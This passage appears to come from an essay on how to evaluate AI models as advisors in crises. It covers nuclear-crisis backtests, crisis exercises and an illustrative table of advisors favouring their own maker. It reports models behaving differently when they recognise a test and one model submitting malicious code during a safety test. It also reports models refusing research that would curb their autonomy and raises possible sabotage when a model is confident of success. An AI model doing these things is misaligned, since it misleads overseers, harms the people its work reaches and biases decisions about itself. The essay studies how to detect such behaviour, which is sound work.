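A low score on nuclear crises would be hard to interpret by itself, because the model would be weak and unfamiliar with much else about the later world. The evaluator should also test it on crises after 1945 that didn't involve nuclear weapons, and compare several reasoning methods on both sets. If the method that does best on the non-nuclear crises beats a forecast based on historical frequency by 0.06 in Brier score on that set, but by only 0.01 on the nuclear one, most of its advantage did not carry over. If another method did best on the nuclear crises, choosing a method by its performance on the non-nuclear ones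 would have been a mistake. A government that chooses an advisor for an AI crisis by its score on historical crises could make the same mistake.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), which covers escalation, the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control, could be a source of topics for the questions. The evaluator would have to phrase the questions in terms that a reader in 1944 would understand. The questions shouldn't only be about whether a nuclear war follows, because "no" would nearly always be right.

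Existing time-sliced models are too weak for more than a small pilot. An evaluator could take talkie, or a version of Ranke-4B whose training data ends before 1945, and first check that it has no information about the bombing of Hiroshima. The evaluator could then give the model a one-paragraph scenario and compare the probabilities it assigns to different continuations.

Even a good result from a stronger model would cover only one new technology, nuclear weapons. Someone has to order their use, whereas an AI system might act by itself. A poor result would be more informative. If a method works on ordinary crises but fails once nuclear weapons are involved, there is little reason to trust it in a crisis that involves a new kind of actor.

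### An advisor that recognises the test

An advisor could have the right skills and still behave differently when its advice matters. A current model can tell that nobody will act on its answer to a question set in October 1962, so its score measures how it behaves under that condition. Adding more historical cases doesn't help, because the model can tell that those are in the past too.

Developers and outside testers have found that models often recognize evaluations. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 deceived less in its tests partly because the model recognized them as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November, reports that the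 newer model showed more signs of recognizing that it was being evaluated.

Even if a model that notices a test doesn't try to deceive the testers, its answers may be a poor guide to its actions. In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute replayed the scenario for its October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was real didn't make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much they had improved. A backtest collects only answers, so it could miss this kind of gap between answers and actions.

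More realistic tests can reduce the problem. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated work that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. But AISI warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage its work only when confident of success, and these tests might not catch such sabotage.

Even a very realistic test can't make Kennedy's file look current to a model whose training data covers 1962. A model trained only on earlier text would lack that clue, but leaders wouldn't consult it. The best evidence about the models they would consult would come from advice that officials actually request and use, with a copy sealed for later scoring, because there would be no artificial test for the model to recognise.

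### When the crisis involves the advisor's maker

In an AI crisis, the options may include shutting down the advisor itself or closing its maker's data centres. Shulman's concern about asking ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI would then apply with much higher stakes. Past crises didn't involve such options, so even excellent performance on them is no evidence that the advice would be impartial.

The company whose system is under suspicion might supply the government's evidence as well as its advice. RAND's players wanted to isolate data centres that might be compromised and to analyse the rogue agent quickly. Many noted that most AI experts work in the private sector, so the government might need AI companies' help.

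Souly reports that some models refused to help with research that would reduce models' autonomy or that concerned their own training. An advisor that lowered its estimate of the danger from its maker's system by a few percentage points would be much harder to catch than one that refused to help.

An evaluator can check for this by changing the company's name in an invented crisis, much as the CSIS researchers changed the names of countries. Suppose companies A and B each supply an advisor. The table shows how often each advisor might recommend shutting down the suspected system when the evidence against it is the same in every case.

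| | A's system suspected | B's system suspected |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor from A | 40% | 70% |
| Advisor from B | 65% | 45% |

If A's system had a better reputation for safety, both advisors should recommend shutting it down less often. Instead, each advisor is more lenient towards its own maker's system, by 30 percentage points in one case and 20 in the other. This comparison can't detect a bias that both advisors share, such as a reluctance to shut down any AI system, but the evaluator could look for one by asking human experts about the same cases. A model that recognises the test could also hide its bias.

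### Exercises with no known answer

Crisis exercises are the nearest thing to a set of cases about advanced AI. Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in RAND's programme within about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now counts hundreds. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games, over four years, of Intelligence Rising, an exercise that explores possible futures for AI. Recurring themes include the destabilising effect of races to develop AI and the difficulty of aligning corporate and national interests.

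How these games unfolded isn't evidence of what would happen in reality. RAND's designers decided that rogue agents had carried out the cyberattack, so an advisor that guessed this in the first half would only have predicted their choice. In the four runs, 33 of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials. Smith and colleagues see games mainly as a way to find out which factors matter when nobody yet knows how those factors are related.

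That is still useful for testing an advisor. An evaluator could give it the file from the first half of the exercise and check whether it notices that the best response depends on who attacked. The players also identified steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications. A good advisor should find some of these too. As with a structural twin, the evaluator could then change one piece of evidence about the attacker and check whether the advice changes.

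Graders who haven't seen the second half can't have hindsight bias, though they may share the players' blind spots.

Exercises can also help evaluators decide when to start recording advice in a real crisis. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which senior officials played Cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. A main issue was when such attacks stop being routine and become a national crisis. An evaluator who seals advice only when a government orders its embassy staff to leave would probably miss a crisis like this. A better trigger might be a developer's report that it has lost control of a system.
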